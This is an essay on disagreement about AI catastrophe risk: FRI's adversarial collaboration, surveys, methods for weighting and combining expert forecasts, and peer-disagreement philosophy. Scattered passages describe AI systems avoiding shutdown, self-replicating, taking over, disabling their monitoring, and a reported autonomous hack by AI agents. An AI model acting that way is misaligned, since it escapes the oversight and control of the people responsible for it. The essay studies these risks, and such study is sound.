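People who start with different priors can still disagree after seeing a lot of the same evidence. A forecast of 20% means odds of 1 to 4, and 0.12% means odds of about 1 to 832. If two people with these forecasts learn something that is ten times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't, they move to 71% and 1.2%. The gap between them grows from 20 percentage points to 70, even though both multiplied their odds by ten. Equally strong evidence in the other direction would instead take them to 2.4% and 0.012%. In both cases,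 the gap in log-odds stays the same.

### Eight weeks of argument

Those two forecasts, 20% and 0.12%, are the final medians from an adversarial collaboration, a study in which opponents work together to find out what divides them. FRI ran it in April and May 2023 and published it in 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues. FRI recruited 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the XPT and had explained their forecasts well. The concerned group were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew about AI, and FRI expected them to put the risk above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, had recommended or approved the concerned participants.

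FRI chose the groups because they disagreed, so the gap between them doesn't show how far apart typical forecasters and experts are. FRI wanted to find out what would narrow the gap. The median sceptic worked on the project for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31. The sceptics read material on AI risk that Open Philanthropy's staff had suggested, and most of them attended question sessions with outside experts. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, and the two had to summarise each other's views.

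The sceptics' median forecast of the probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Some sceptics raised their forecasts and others lowered them. Six of the 11 concerned participants lowered theirs, and none raised them. Three of those six gave policy responses to AI as their reason. GPT-4 had just come out, and governments were starting to react.

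The two groups seem to have understood each other. In a final survey, each listed the best arguments on both sides, and the lists were similar. However, a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) summary pointed out that the sceptics' account of the concerned group's case omitted its first argument, that survival requires many things to go right. In the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published, Karger said he saw no evidence that 1,000 hours of discussion would have produced agreement. But the sceptics had already stayed below 1% through months of argument in the XPT, so FRI had selected people who were hard to persuade.

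### What counted as a catastrophe

The study defined an existential catastrophe as human extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse". A collapse meant that world output fell below $1 trillion a year in 2022 dollars, or the population fell below one million, before 2100 and stayed there for at least a million years. A catastrophe counted as caused by AI only if more than 80% of a panel of Open Philanthropy researchers believed that it wouldn't have happened without advances in AI after 2022.

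Many AI takeovers would not meet this definition. AI systems could take control of governments and most of the world's resources while the economy boomed and billions of people survived but were powerless. Even a takeover that killed billions wouldn't count if a few million people survived and output stayed high. Someone who expects one of these takeovers could give a low forecast and still be very worried. One concerned participant lowered their forecast from 65% to 55%, partly because they decided there was a 10% chance of a takeover without extinction.

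FRI also asked about a less extreme event, AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years. The concerned group's median was 32% and the sceptics' was 1%. The ratio between the medians was about 32, compared with 167 for existential catastrophe, but the gap in percentage points was larger. The definition of existential catastrophe therefore explains some of the ratio, but the groups still disagreed about whether AI would kill most people. The gap might have been different for a question about takeover without mass death.

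### How to score a crux

A crux is a question whose answer would move two disagreeing people closer together. The participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas, and FRI turned the most promising into forecasting questions, nearly all with a deadline around 2030. Each participant estimated the probability that the answer would be yes, and the probability of catastrophe if it was. FRI then calculated the probability of catastrophe if the answer was no. It could do this because the two conditional forecasts, weighted by the probability of each answer, must average to the participant's overall forecast.

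The best crux was whether METR (an organisation that tests AI systems, then called ARC Evals) or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could plan their own replication, acquire resources and avoid being shut down "in the wild". The table gives two participants' forecasts, under the aliases FRI used.

| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
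| Catastrophe by 2100, overall | 0.2% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Probability of the crux | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Catastrophe if the crux happens | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Catastrophe if it doesn't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

To weight the two cases, Rosenberg and colleagues combine the pair's probabilities for the crux by taking the geometric mean of their odds, which gives 22.2%. The expected gap is then

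0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 = 21.7 points

This is one point, or about 5%, less than the present gap. The study's official measure, which uses logarithms, also gives about 5%.

The gap shrinks in this calculation only because Blake and Yael disagree about how likely the crux is. If Blake also gave it 31.5%, the expected gap would stay at 22.7 points. A good crux therefore has to be something the two people expect to turn out differently. Rosenberg and colleagues give an idealised example in which Alice puts the risk at 60% and is 99% sure that AGI will arrive, while Bob puts the risk at 1% and the chance of AGI at 1%. Alice would still say 60% whether or not AGI arrived. Bob would say 60% if it did and 0.4% if it didn't. The combined probability of AGI is 50%, so the expected gap falls from 59 points to about 30.

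FRI also measured how much each person could expect to learn from a crux. Suppose someone's forecast is 20%, and a crux has a 35% chance of happening. They would move to 28% if it happened and to 15.7% if it didn't. On FRI's logarithmic scale, this crux provides only about 2% of the information that knowing the final outcome would, even though it seems like a useful question. The study's low scores are partly due to this demanding standard.

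### Which questions divided the groups

The median sceptic gave the METR crux a 1% chance but would raise their risk estimate from 0.1% to 1% if it happened. The median concerned participant gave it a 25% chance and would lower their risk estimate from 25% to about 23% if it didn't happen. Since both groups thought it more likely not to happen, most of the expected convergence came from the concerned group becoming slightly less worried after several years without it.

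Another question would be expected to push the groups further apart. It asked whether at least three of five named AI alignment researchers would say by 2030 that their estimates of the risk had halved. If they did, the median concerned participant's estimate would drop to 6%, while the median sceptic's wouldn't change. The sceptics' most informative question was whether the XPT superforecasters' median would reach 5%. Each group expected to learn most from people who already thought like them. Rosenberg and colleagues suspect that participants took a change of mind among people they trusted as a sign of new evidence, rather than simply deferring to them.

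Economic growth was a poor crux. The median person in each group wouldn't change their forecast if US growth averaged at least 4% a year from 2023 to 2030. The concerned group gave a 43% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, while the sceptics gave 2%. But ten of the 22 participants thought such growth would mean a higher risk of catastrophe, eight thought it would mean a lower one, and four saw no effect. Some would take it as a sign that people had learned to control powerful AI, and others as a sign that AI had become powerful enough to be dangerous.

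FRI's results don't show that 95% of the disagreement will remain in 2030, because FRI tested cruxes one at a time and didn't ask what participants would think if several surprising things happened together. The sceptics' low forecasts also limited how much they could expect to change. Someone whose forecast is 0.1% can't consistently think there's more than a 10% chance they'll later raise it to 1% or more, because a 10% chance of a 1% forecast already accounts for the full 0.1%.

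The conditional forecasts were shaky. One crux described two AI disasters, the second worse than the first. After about ten minutes' thought, the median concerned participant put the risk of existential catastrophe at 37% if this happened. When FRI asked for about an hour's thought, the median was 17%. With only 11 people in each group, the ranking of many cruxes could also be due to chance.

### The cruxes since 2023

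Most of the near-term cruxes run until 2030, so they can resolve early only if the answer is "yes". At least one seems to have done so. It asked whether AI would be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture or an open problem from either David Hilbert's list or the Millennium Prize list. OpenAI's September 2026 solution to the Navier–Stokes problem appears to qualify, because the question requires only that a panel agree that AI found the key pieces, so the Clay Institute's two-year wait doesn't apply.

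The sceptics had given this a 20% chance and the concerned group 10%, so the result favours the sceptics by 2 to 1. However, the XPT's superforecasters had done worse than its experts on mathematics. Neither group had thought the result mattered much for risk. If AI solved such a problem, the median forecast of catastrophe was 0.12% among the sceptics and 20% in the concerned group. If it didn't, the medians were 0.10% and about 24%.

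Another crux was whether an AI system would be more accurate in 2030 than the median of ten superforecasters on 100 questions. The sceptics gave this a 19% chance and the concerned group 33%. It also looks more likely now than either group expected, because AI systems have since roughly matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, although FRI's question is about performance in 2030.

OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026. This is relevant to a crux about power-seeking, because the study counts autonomous hacking as power-seeking behaviour. But the crux resolves "yes" only if the system cost at least $10 million and its developer tries to disable or destroy it after such behaviour. The sceptics gave a "yes" a 5% chance and the concerned group 30%. The hack alone doesn't resolve this crux or the METR one, which requires evaluators to find three specific abilities.

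### A thousand years instead of 77

The groups agreed more when FRI asked about a longer period and a wider range of harms from AI. These included extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a fall in average well-being below 4 on a ten-point scale. The table gives the medians for at least one of these outcomes occurring. The rows don't add up because each is a separate median.

| Period | Concerned | Sceptics |
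|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time before 3023 | 40% | 30% |

Much of the convergence comes from including a wider range of harms. For these harms before 2100, the concerned group's median estimate is less than five times the sceptics', compared with 167 times for existential catastrophe. Extending the period reduces the ratio to 1.3. Nobody has a record of accurate forecasting over a thousand years, so the similar estimates may partly reflect people's habit of giving middling answers to questions they know little about.

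The groups also disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median date was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450, with three of the 11 sceptics answering "never". Yet both groups gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. The sceptics expected that some important tasks would still need people, that robots would lag behind software, and that society might decide against using powerful AI widely. Karger suggested in his interview that the groups might also have had different ideas of how capable an AI that met the 95% definition would be.

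### Success or failure by default

The sceptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned group from what happened to other species, such as large mammals on most continents, after humans arrived. Both groups appeal to history but disagree about which history is relevant to AI.

The two groups also broke the problem into different steps. A concerned participant with the alias Teshi said the sceptics asked what would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, while the concerned group asked what would have to go right for it to survive. For example, if extinction takes five steps, each with a 25% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the total risk is 0.25⁵, or about 0.1%. If survival takes three steps, each with a 90% chance, humanity survives with a probability of 0.9³, or 73%, and the risk is 27%. The probabilities for the steps are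 invented and none sounds extreme, but the resulting risks are close to the two groups' initial medians.

Someone who accepted both sets of numbers would be contradicting themselves, so working through the problem both ways is a useful check on reasoning. A sceptic may find, for example, that they treated the five steps as independent when an AI capable of the first would probably manage the others. A concerned person may find that they called something necessary for survival when people could survive without it.

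*Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk disagreements in ML* argues that most machine learning researchers assume AI will go well until overwhelming evidence shows otherwise, though they don't firmly believe that it will. If so, two researchers could draw opposite conclusions from the same inconclusive experiment because they disagree about which side has to prove its case.

The concerned group also put more weight on theoretical arguments with several steps. One reader of FRI's summary suggested that anyone predicting a break with the past has to argue this way, since there is no precedent to cite. Another replied that this doesn't make such arguments more reliable, because long arguments about the future usually turn out to be wrong. Both points are fair, but we would need a record of how often such arguments turn out to be right to know how much weight they deserve.

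### Whether unfamiliarity explains low concern

A simpler explanation is that many AI researchers don't know the arguments. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with experience in AI. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly researchers who had published at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, along with about 100 doctoral students and a few professional contacts. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from the Cambridge fellowship where Field did the study.

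Field asked how well people knew several terms, including "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals tend to pursue the same intermediate aims, such as gaining resources and avoiding shutdown. Only 21% knew it fairly well or well, and 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it. People who knew the term better were less likely to agree that catastrophic risks are overstated. Among those familiar with "scalable oversight", which means supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of those unfamiliar with the term.

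Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research, but the link is weak. The correlation between knowing the term "instrumental convergence" and thinking the risks are overstated was −0.23, so each accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other.

The safety researchers alone could have produced most of that correlation. They made up about 9% of the sample, and on a five-point scale they rated their agreement that the risks are overstated at 1.6 on average, compared with about 3.3 for everyone else. Suppose they also averaged 3.4 on the familiarity scale, which runs from 0 to 4, and everyone else averaged 1.1. These differences alone would create a correlation of about −0.2, even if knowing the term were unrelated to opinion among other researchers. Safety researchers learn these terms at work, and many chose the work because they were already worried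 about the risks.

Self-selection could have the same effect. Suppose Field had emailed 100 people who knew the arguments and 100 who didn't, with half of each group worried. If 20% of the informed, worried people replied and 10% of everyone else did, two thirds of the informed respondents would be worried, compared with half of the uninformed. The survey would then show a link between knowing the arguments and being worried that didn't exist among the people invited.

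Field also ran an experiment that avoids this problem. He randomly assigned each participant one of four short passages. Three warned about AI or other technologies, and the fourth was a news article that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk. None of them changed opinions by a statistically significant amount. This is weak evidence against the idea that sceptics just need to hear the arguments, because the passages took less than five minutes to read and only 87 people, or about 22 per passage, reached the last part of the survey.

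FRI's sceptics are a stronger test of whether unfamiliarity with the arguments explains low concern. They spent a median of 80 hours on the subject, and some of them listed instrumental convergence among the other side's best arguments, but their median risk estimate was still 0.12%. Unfamiliarity can't explain that estimate, though it could explain some of the low concern among researchers who have never heard the term "instrumental convergence".

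## How much weight each opinion should get

It seems fair to give less weight to the opinions of any AI researchers who have never heard the main arguments about catastrophe. But changing the weights also moves the centre of the group, which changes how far everyone is from it. Changing the formula for combining the answers has the same effect, even when everyone's answer counts equally.

### Three centres for the same answers

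Besides the median, or middle answer, two common measures of a group's centre are the arithmetic mean and the geometric mean of odds. The arithmetic mean is the sum of the answers divided by the number of people. The geometric mean of odds is the nth root of the product of n people's odds, converted back to a probability. This is equivalent to averaging their log-odds.

The XPT's medians for human extinction from AI by 2100 were 0.38% for superforecasters and 3% for AI experts. If we treat these as two forecasts with equal weight, their arithmetic mean is 1.69%. The geometric mean of their odds (about 0.0038 and 0.031) is 0.0109, which is a probability of about 1.07%. Someone who says 1.3% is therefore below the arithmetic mean but above the geometric mean.

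The gap can be larger in a bigger group. The table starts with the nine invented estimates from the earlier example (0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 10% and 20%) and changes one answer at a time.

| Group | Median | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The nine people | 5% | 6.0% | 2.7% |
| The nine and a tenth who says 50% | 5% | 10.4% | 3.8% |
| The nine, with 0.1% changed to 0.0001% | 5% | 5.9% | 1.3% |

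One high answer nearly doubles the arithmetic mean and one tiny answer halves the geometric mean, but neither changes the median. A single answer of exactly 0% would make the geometric mean zero, and seven XPT participants gave that answer for extinction. An analyst who uses the geometric mean has to drop the zeros or replace them with a small number, and the result depends on which number they pick.

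### When each mean makes sense

The online essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* defends using the arithmetic mean when one expert is right and we don't know which. If 0.38% and 3% each have a 50% chance of being the correct estimate, the overall probability of extinction is 1.69%. The essay adds that probabilities, not log-odds, are the right scale for decisions.

The arithmetic mean also keeps probabilities consistent with one another. Suppose exactly one of three events must happen, and each of three experts gives a different event 50% and the other two 25%. The arithmetic mean for each event is a third. The geometric mean of odds gives each about 32.5%, so the three add up to only about 97%.

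The geometric mean of odds is consistent in a different way, because it gives the same result whether we update on new evidence before or after combining forecasts. Suppose both XPT groups see evidence that multiplies their odds of extinction by ten. The arithmetic mean gives 13.6% if the groups update before we average their forecasts, and 14.7% if we average first and then update the result. The geometric mean of odds gives 9.8% in either order. This makes it attractive when people agree on how to read new evidence and differ only in their starting estimates.

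One reader of the essay simulated well-calibrated experts who had each followed a developing situation up to a different moment. Averaging log-odds worked better because the experts with the most extreme forecasts had usually seen the most. Another reader said that log-odds averages and medians both far outperformed the arithmetic mean in the cases they cared about. However, *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) notes that the weighted arithmetic mean often beats more sophisticated methods, which tend to overfit past data.

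For the risk of extinction from AI, the arithmetic mean seems better for someone who must act and can't tell which group to trust. The geometric mean gives a lot of influence to very low answers such as 0.0001%, which may be mostly noise. The median is safest for describing what a typical member of a group thinks, but it isn't an estimate of the risk.

### Extremizing

Sometimes the right combined forecast is higher or lower than every individual forecast, so no average can produce it. Suppose two people forecast whether a coin will land heads, and the coin's probability of heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Each has seen one earlier toss, which came up heads, so each forecasts two thirds. If they saw the same toss, the combined forecast should also be two thirds. If they saw different tosses, it should be three quarters, because the coin has landed heads twice. *Algorithmic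 Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) concludes that, in general, we should average forecasts when people's evidence overlaps and do something closer to adding the evidence when it doesn't.

Extremizing is a rough way to add together the information that experts don't share. After averaging, the analyst moves the result further from the shared prior. In log-odds, this means multiplying the average's distance from the prior by a number greater than 1. In *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, Neyman and Roughgarden (2021) studied forecasts of quantities such as economic growth. They assumed that each additional expert's information is worth less than the last expert's. Under that assumption, extremizing guarantees better worst-case performance than averaging alone, and the multiplier that gives their guarantee approaches √3, or about 1.73, as the number of experts grows. They also show that no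 single multiplier suits every group. If everyone has the same information, the analyst shouldn't extremize at all.

For AI extinction, we don't know whether extremizing should raise or lower the forecast, because that depends on the prior. Applying the multiplier of 1.73 to the XPT's geometric mean of 1.07% would lower the forecast to 0.04% if the prior was 50%, but raise it to 5.9% if the prior was 0.1%. Since the two sides disagree about the prior, neither would have reason to accept the other's adjustment. There is also little reason to extremize at all, because their evidence overlaps heavily. They have read many of the same arguments and watched the same AI systems improve.

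### Cooke's classical model

So far everyone has had the same weight. The best-known method for weighting people unequally is the mathematician Roger Cooke's classical model, which analysts have used to combine experts' judgements on volcanoes, nuclear safety and food-borne disease.

The experts first answer seed questions. The analyst knows the answers, or soon will, but the experts don't. In a study for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, one seed question was how many of 11,277 raw ground beef samples tested positive for *Salmonella* in 2016. The answer was 200. For each question, an expert gives a median, a low value that they think the truth has a 5% chance of being below, and a high value that they think it has a 5% chance of being above.

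These three values divide the possible answers into four ranges. The truth should fall in them 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. The calibration score measures how well an expert's results fit that pattern. Cooke, in *Classical Model Performance Measures and Combination*, calculates it from

2N × Σ s ln(s/p)

where N is the number of seed questions, s is the share of true answers that fell in a range, p is the share that should have, and Σ means adding up the four ranges. The score is the probability that an expert with accurate ranges would do at least this badly by chance. A score near 0 means that the expert's probabilities are very unlikely to be right.

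The information score measures how narrow the expert's ranges are, compared with spreading the probability evenly over all plausible values. Doubling this score roughly corresponds to halving the distance between the outer values. The analyst multiplies each expert's calibration score by their information score, and gives no weight to experts whose calibration is below a cut-off. The analyst chooses the cut-off that makes the combined forecast score best on the seed questions. Each remaining expert's weight is their product divided by the sum of the remaining experts' products.

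The table shows three invented experts who each answered ten seed questions, with a cut-off of 0.05.

| Expert | True answers in the four ranges | Calibration | Information | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 4, 5, 0 | 0.68 | 1.0 | 0.68 | 70% |
| B | 1, 5, 2, 2 | 0.19 | 1.5 | 0.29 | 30% |
| C | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 2.0 | 0.004 | 0% |

Expert C gave the narrowest ranges, but six of the ten true answers fell outside them. Even without the cut-off, C would get only 0.4% of the weight, because calibration scores vary far more than information scores.

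Now suppose that B and C both put some risk at 1% and A puts it at 20%. With equal weights, the arithmetic mean is 7.3%, and A is much further from it than the others are. With Cooke's weights, the mean is 14.3%, and A is the closest. An outlier's estimate can even become the panel's average. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) reports that in 12 of 33 studies, the best combined forecast had the same score as the best single expert.

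### Whether performance weights beat equal weights

Analysts seldom learn the answers to the questions they care about, so they test the model by splitting up the seed questions. Colson and Cooke calculated weights from 80% of each study's seed questions and tested them on the rest, repeating this for every possible split. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of 33 studies, which would happen by chance about one time in a thousand. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) extended the test to 49 studies, and performance weights did better in 42.

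The performance-weighted forecasts won because they were more precise, with noticeably narrower ranges. On the held-out questions, their average calibration score was 0.43, compared with 0.54 for equal weights. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would average 0.5, so neither score is bad, but the performance-weighted forecasts were slightly less reliable. Someone who mostly wants to avoid overconfidence about a catastrophe might reasonably prefer equal weights.

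Performance weights improved single best guesses only modestly. Cooke and colleagues compared performance weights and equal weights with a simple average of the experts' medians. The simple average's error was 1.65 times as large as the error with performance weights and 1.46 times as large as the error with equal weights. Most of the improvement therefore came from asking experts for ranges and combining them, and performance weights cut the remaining error by about 12%.

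Differences in skill seem to be real. About three quarters of the 530 experts had calibration scores below 0.05. To check whether this was bad luck, Cooke and colleagues randomly shuffled each panel's answers among its members 1,000 times. The real panel's average calibration was in the top 5% of the shuffled results in 20 of the 49 studies, whereas two or three would be expected if luck explained everything.

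Critics have doubted that the weights work on new questions. In *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, Clemen (2008) asked how the model performs outside the seed questions used to set the weights, and whether it encourages experts to be honest. He removed one seed question at a time and used the others to predict it. Performance weights won in only nine of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Colson and Cooke also cite two analyses by Lin and Cheng. The first found a significant advantage in 28 studies, and the second found no significant advantage in 40.

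Cooke (2008), in *Response to discussants*, replied that removing one question at a time gives more weight to whoever answered the missing question badly. Colson and Cooke illustrate this with two experts who give a coin an 80% and a 20% chance of heads. After equal numbers of heads and tails, they deserve equal weight, and their combined forecast is 50%. If one tail is removed, the first expert looks four times as good as the second. The new combined forecast gives tails only a 32% chance, so it does worse on the removed toss. This is a convincing explanation of why Clemen's test was pessimistic. Still, most of the favourable evidence comes from Cooke and his collaborators. All of it concerns seed questions, and no one has shown that the weights work for events decades away.

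A newer criticism, from *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026), is that the calibration score treats every seed question as a separate test, even when questions share a cause. If ten questions all depend on the oil price and the price surprises everyone, a well-calibrated expert can miss all ten. In Calleo's simulations, the usual score rejected up to 68% of perfectly calibrated experts, when it should have rejected 5%. In three real studies, he estimates that 18 to 21 seed questions were equivalent to only 11 to 13 independent ones.

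### Rewarding people who improve the crowd

In *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds*, Budescu and Chen (2014) measure how much each person improves the crowd's forecast. They score the crowd's average with and without that person and take the difference. They then drop people who make the forecast worse and weight the others in proportion to their contribution.

Suppose three people give an event 30%, 30% and 60%, and it happens. Their average is 40%, which gives a Brier score of 0.72. Without the third person, the average would be 30% and the score 0.98, so that person improved the crowd's score by 0.26. Without one of the others, the average would be 45% and the score about 0.61, so each of the other two made the score worse by about 0.11. If the event hadn't happened, only the third person would have made the score worse.

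Budescu and Chen tested the method on 1,233 people who forecast almost 200 current events, and it beat both equal weights and weights based on each person's own accuracy. Chen, Budescu and colleagues (2016) later supported it with results from a multi-year geopolitical tournament. The method suits a study of outliers because someone who is often alone and right adds much more than someone who repeats the majority view, even when the majority is right. But an outlier could be right once by luck, so the method needs many resolved questions.

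### What to ask about AI risk

All of these weights require questions with known answers. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, calls calibration against ground truth "a key unresolved challenge" and adds that suitable experts are scarce and the procedures expensive. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a more modest practice in which experts do simple calibration exercises and superforecasters then question their reasoning. This training may improve the experts' answers, but it doesn't show whose deserve more weight.

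Good seed questions would cover each step towards a catastrophe. Researchers could ask experts how long a software task the best model will complete by a certain date (capabilities), how often a new model will try to disable its monitoring in a specified test (loss of control), and how many days the median company will take to install an urgent security fix (society's response). Cooke and colleagues note that useful seed questions often come from measurements that someone has already made but not published. AI companies and government institutes have many unpublished safety tests, so researchers could score experts on those without waiting years, provided they left out anyone who had seen the results.

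The choice of seed question topics could decide which forecasters get the most weight. In the XPT, questions about AI benchmarks would have given the experts more weight than questions about hydrogen prices would have. Benchmark questions also share a cause, the overall pace of AI progress. Calleo calculates that if every pair of seed questions has a correlation of at least 0.25, even an unlimited number of them is worth no more than about 15 independent ones.

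Skill on the seed questions might also be a poor guide to skill at forecasting catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute found near-zero correlations between accuracy and risk estimates, so weighting the XPT's participants by accuracy would probably have barely changed the central risk estimate.

### A thousand opinions can be worth three

Weights must also account for how much people's errors overlap. Clemen and Winkler (1985) showed in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* that a set of dependent sources is worth the same as a smaller number of independent ones.

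Suppose n people are equally reliable, and the correlation between any two people's errors is r. If r is 0, one person's mistake tells us nothing about another's, and if r is 1, everyone makes the same mistake. When each person's error has variance σ², the variance of their average is

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

The average of m independent people would have a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent opinions:

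m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

| Correlation | 10 people | 100 people | 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.05 | 6.9 | 16.8 | 19.6 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

However many people give an opinion, the effective number of independent opinions can't exceed 1/r, where r is the correlation between opinions. With a correlation of 0.3, 1,000 opinions are worth about 3.3 independent ones, hardly more than 100 opinions would be. Even with a correlation of 0.1, the opinions of the 2,778 researchers in AI Impacts' 2023 survey would be worth about ten independent ones.

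AI researchers could easily make the same mistakes, because they take similar courses, read the same papers, attend the same conferences and often work for the same few companies. Errors may be more correlated in the AI safety community, which is smaller and whose members also share funders and a set of founding arguments. But nobody has measured the correlation in either group. Wide disagreement within a group doesn't show that the correlation is low, because estimates can be far apart and still all be too high or all be too low.

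Suppose the correlation between individual researchers' errors is 0.3 among 2,000 AI researchers and 0.6 among 200 safety researchers. The AI researchers then count as 3.3 independent opinions and the safety researchers as 1.7. A headcount would give the AI researchers ten times as much weight, but by this calculation they deserve only twice as much. If the two groups' errors are unrelated, adding the safety researchers raises the total from 3.3 to 5, whereas adding another million AI researchers would barely raise it. That is a good reason to include small groups with a different background, even if their members have similar opinions.

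Resolved questions provide an estimate of r, the correlation between forecasters' errors. In a large group, r is roughly the squared error of the average forecast divided by the squared error of a typical individual forecast. If averaging removes 70% of the squared error, r is about 0.3. This estimate might not hold for forecasts of catastrophe, where people have much less feedback to correct a shared mistake.

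The formula also leaves out the quality of the information people have in common. A thousand chemists who learned the periodic table from similar textbooks have highly correlated opinions about it, and those opinions are correct. High correlation means that the thousandth opinion adds little to the first few, but it isn't a reason to think the first few are wrong.

### Choosing the weights after seeing the answers

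As with the choice of scale, someone who has already seen the answers can choose weights that make an opponent the outlier. The table combines the XPT's 0.38% and 3% in different ways.

| Weights | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| 90% superforecasters, 10% AI experts | 0.64% | 0.47% |
| Equal | 1.69% | 1.07% |
| 10% superforecasters, 90% AI experts | 2.74% | 2.45% |

A critic of the AI experts could use the first row, where the experts' 3% is about five or six times the centre, and justify its weights by the superforecasters' tested skill. A critic of the superforecasters could use the last row, where the superforecasters' 0.38% is about a seventh of the centre, and justify its weights by the experts' better record on AI. Counting every person equally is still a choice of weights. The XPT had 88 superforecasters and 29 AI experts on this question, so the superforecasters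 would get 75% of the weight.

One remedy is to settle the whole method before collecting any forecasts, including the seed questions, the scoring rule, the cut-off and the formula for combining answers. Cooke's model partly does this, since an expert's weight depends on their answers to the seed questions, not on their opinion about the main question. But the analyst still writes the seed questions. The software also has a setting that makes poor calibration scores less severe, though Calleo notes that guidance discourages using it to steer the results.

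Fixing the weights in advance works less well for AI risk, because everyone already knows roughly what each group thinks. An analyst who wants a low estimate can decide in advance to give superforecasters more weight. It would help if both sides agreed on the weights, as the sceptics and the concerned group might in another adversarial collaboration, or if they were set by someone who doesn't know which experts gave which forecasts.

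The other remedy is to report the results under several weighting schemes. In the table, the centre ranges from 0.47% to 2.74%. A forecast of 20% is at least seven times higher than each of these figures, so it is not typical under any of them, although whether it is an outlier also depends on how widely the group's answers vary. A forecast of 1% is above the centre in two cases and below it in four, so any claim that the forecaster is unusually worried or unusually calm would depend on the weights.

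## What follows from being an outlier

Suppose a forecaster named Maya puts the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 40%. Her group's average is 5%, and she is well above the centre under any reasonable weighting. She could keep her forecast, adopt the group's, or settle somewhere in between. Philosophers who study peer disagreement ask which of these is rational when the people who disagree seem equally well placed to judge.

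The argument for moving towards the group has four premises:

1. Maya's view is far from the group's.
2. The group's members are at least as reliable as she is on this question.
3. Their opinions are independent enough for their number to count.
4. Apart from the dispute itself, she has no reason to think she knows something they don't.

The conclusion is that she should move towards their view. Even if all four premises are true, this follows only if disagreement among equals is a reason to change one's mind, and philosophers dispute how strong a reason it is.

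### Why an equal's disagreement matters

In *Epistemology of Disagreement*, Christensen (2007) imagines friends splitting a restaurant bill. One works out that each share is $43, and another gets $45. The two have done this many times, and when they disagreed, each was right equally often. Neither is tired, and neither has drunk more than the other. Christensen thinks each should now treat the two answers as about equally likely. He also thinks that if two meteorologists with the same data and equally good records give rain a 55% and a 45% chance, each should move towards the other's forecast.

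In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Elga (2007) argues for the equal weight view, that people should give a peer's conclusion the same weight as their own. He defines a peer as someone they would have expected, before thinking the question through, to be as likely as they are to be right if the two disagreed.

Elga's main argument uses two friends who judge a long series of horse races without learning the results. Suppose one of them could reasonably be 70% confident of being right whenever they disagree. After 100 disagreements, that friend would expect to have been right in about 70 and would conclude that they were the better judge, without having checked any results. Elga finds this absurd. He also accepts that, on his view, someone with 99 independent peers should give their own assessment only a hundredth of the weight.

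An outlier could defend their estimate by saying that two people can read the same evidence differently and both be reasonable. Christensen replies with an example of two doctors who disagree about a diagnosis. The first gives theory A a 65% chance because it is simpler, while the second gives it 35% because the rival theory fits the data better. Theory A calls for an excruciating treatment. Christensen thinks the first doctor can't prescribe it while admitting that the second doctor's 35% has just as much support. Someone who wants governments to act on a 40% chance of catastrophe has a similar problem if they also call 1% equally reasonable.

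### Why the evidence still counts

Kelly objects in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence* that the equal weight view makes the original evidence irrelevant. Suppose two people have the same evidence, which supports a probability of 20%, but one says 20% and the other says 80%. Under the equal weight view, both should move to 50%, whatever the evidence was. In another of his cases, the evidence supports 30%, but two people misread it and say 70% and 90%, then compare estimates and settle on 80%. Under that view, 80% is now a reasonable belief, although neither person had a good reason for a high estimate.

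Kelly proposes the Total Evidence View, on which people should consider both the original evidence and the fact that others read it differently. Even someone who has read the evidence correctly should usually move a little toward the others' view. He imagines a mathematician who proves a famous conjecture and shows the proof to one colleague after another, each of whom independently decides that it fails. The proof is sound, but the mathematician should still become less confident, because so many rejections usually mean that a proof is wrong. The opinions of enough independent peers can outweigh the original evidence almost completely.

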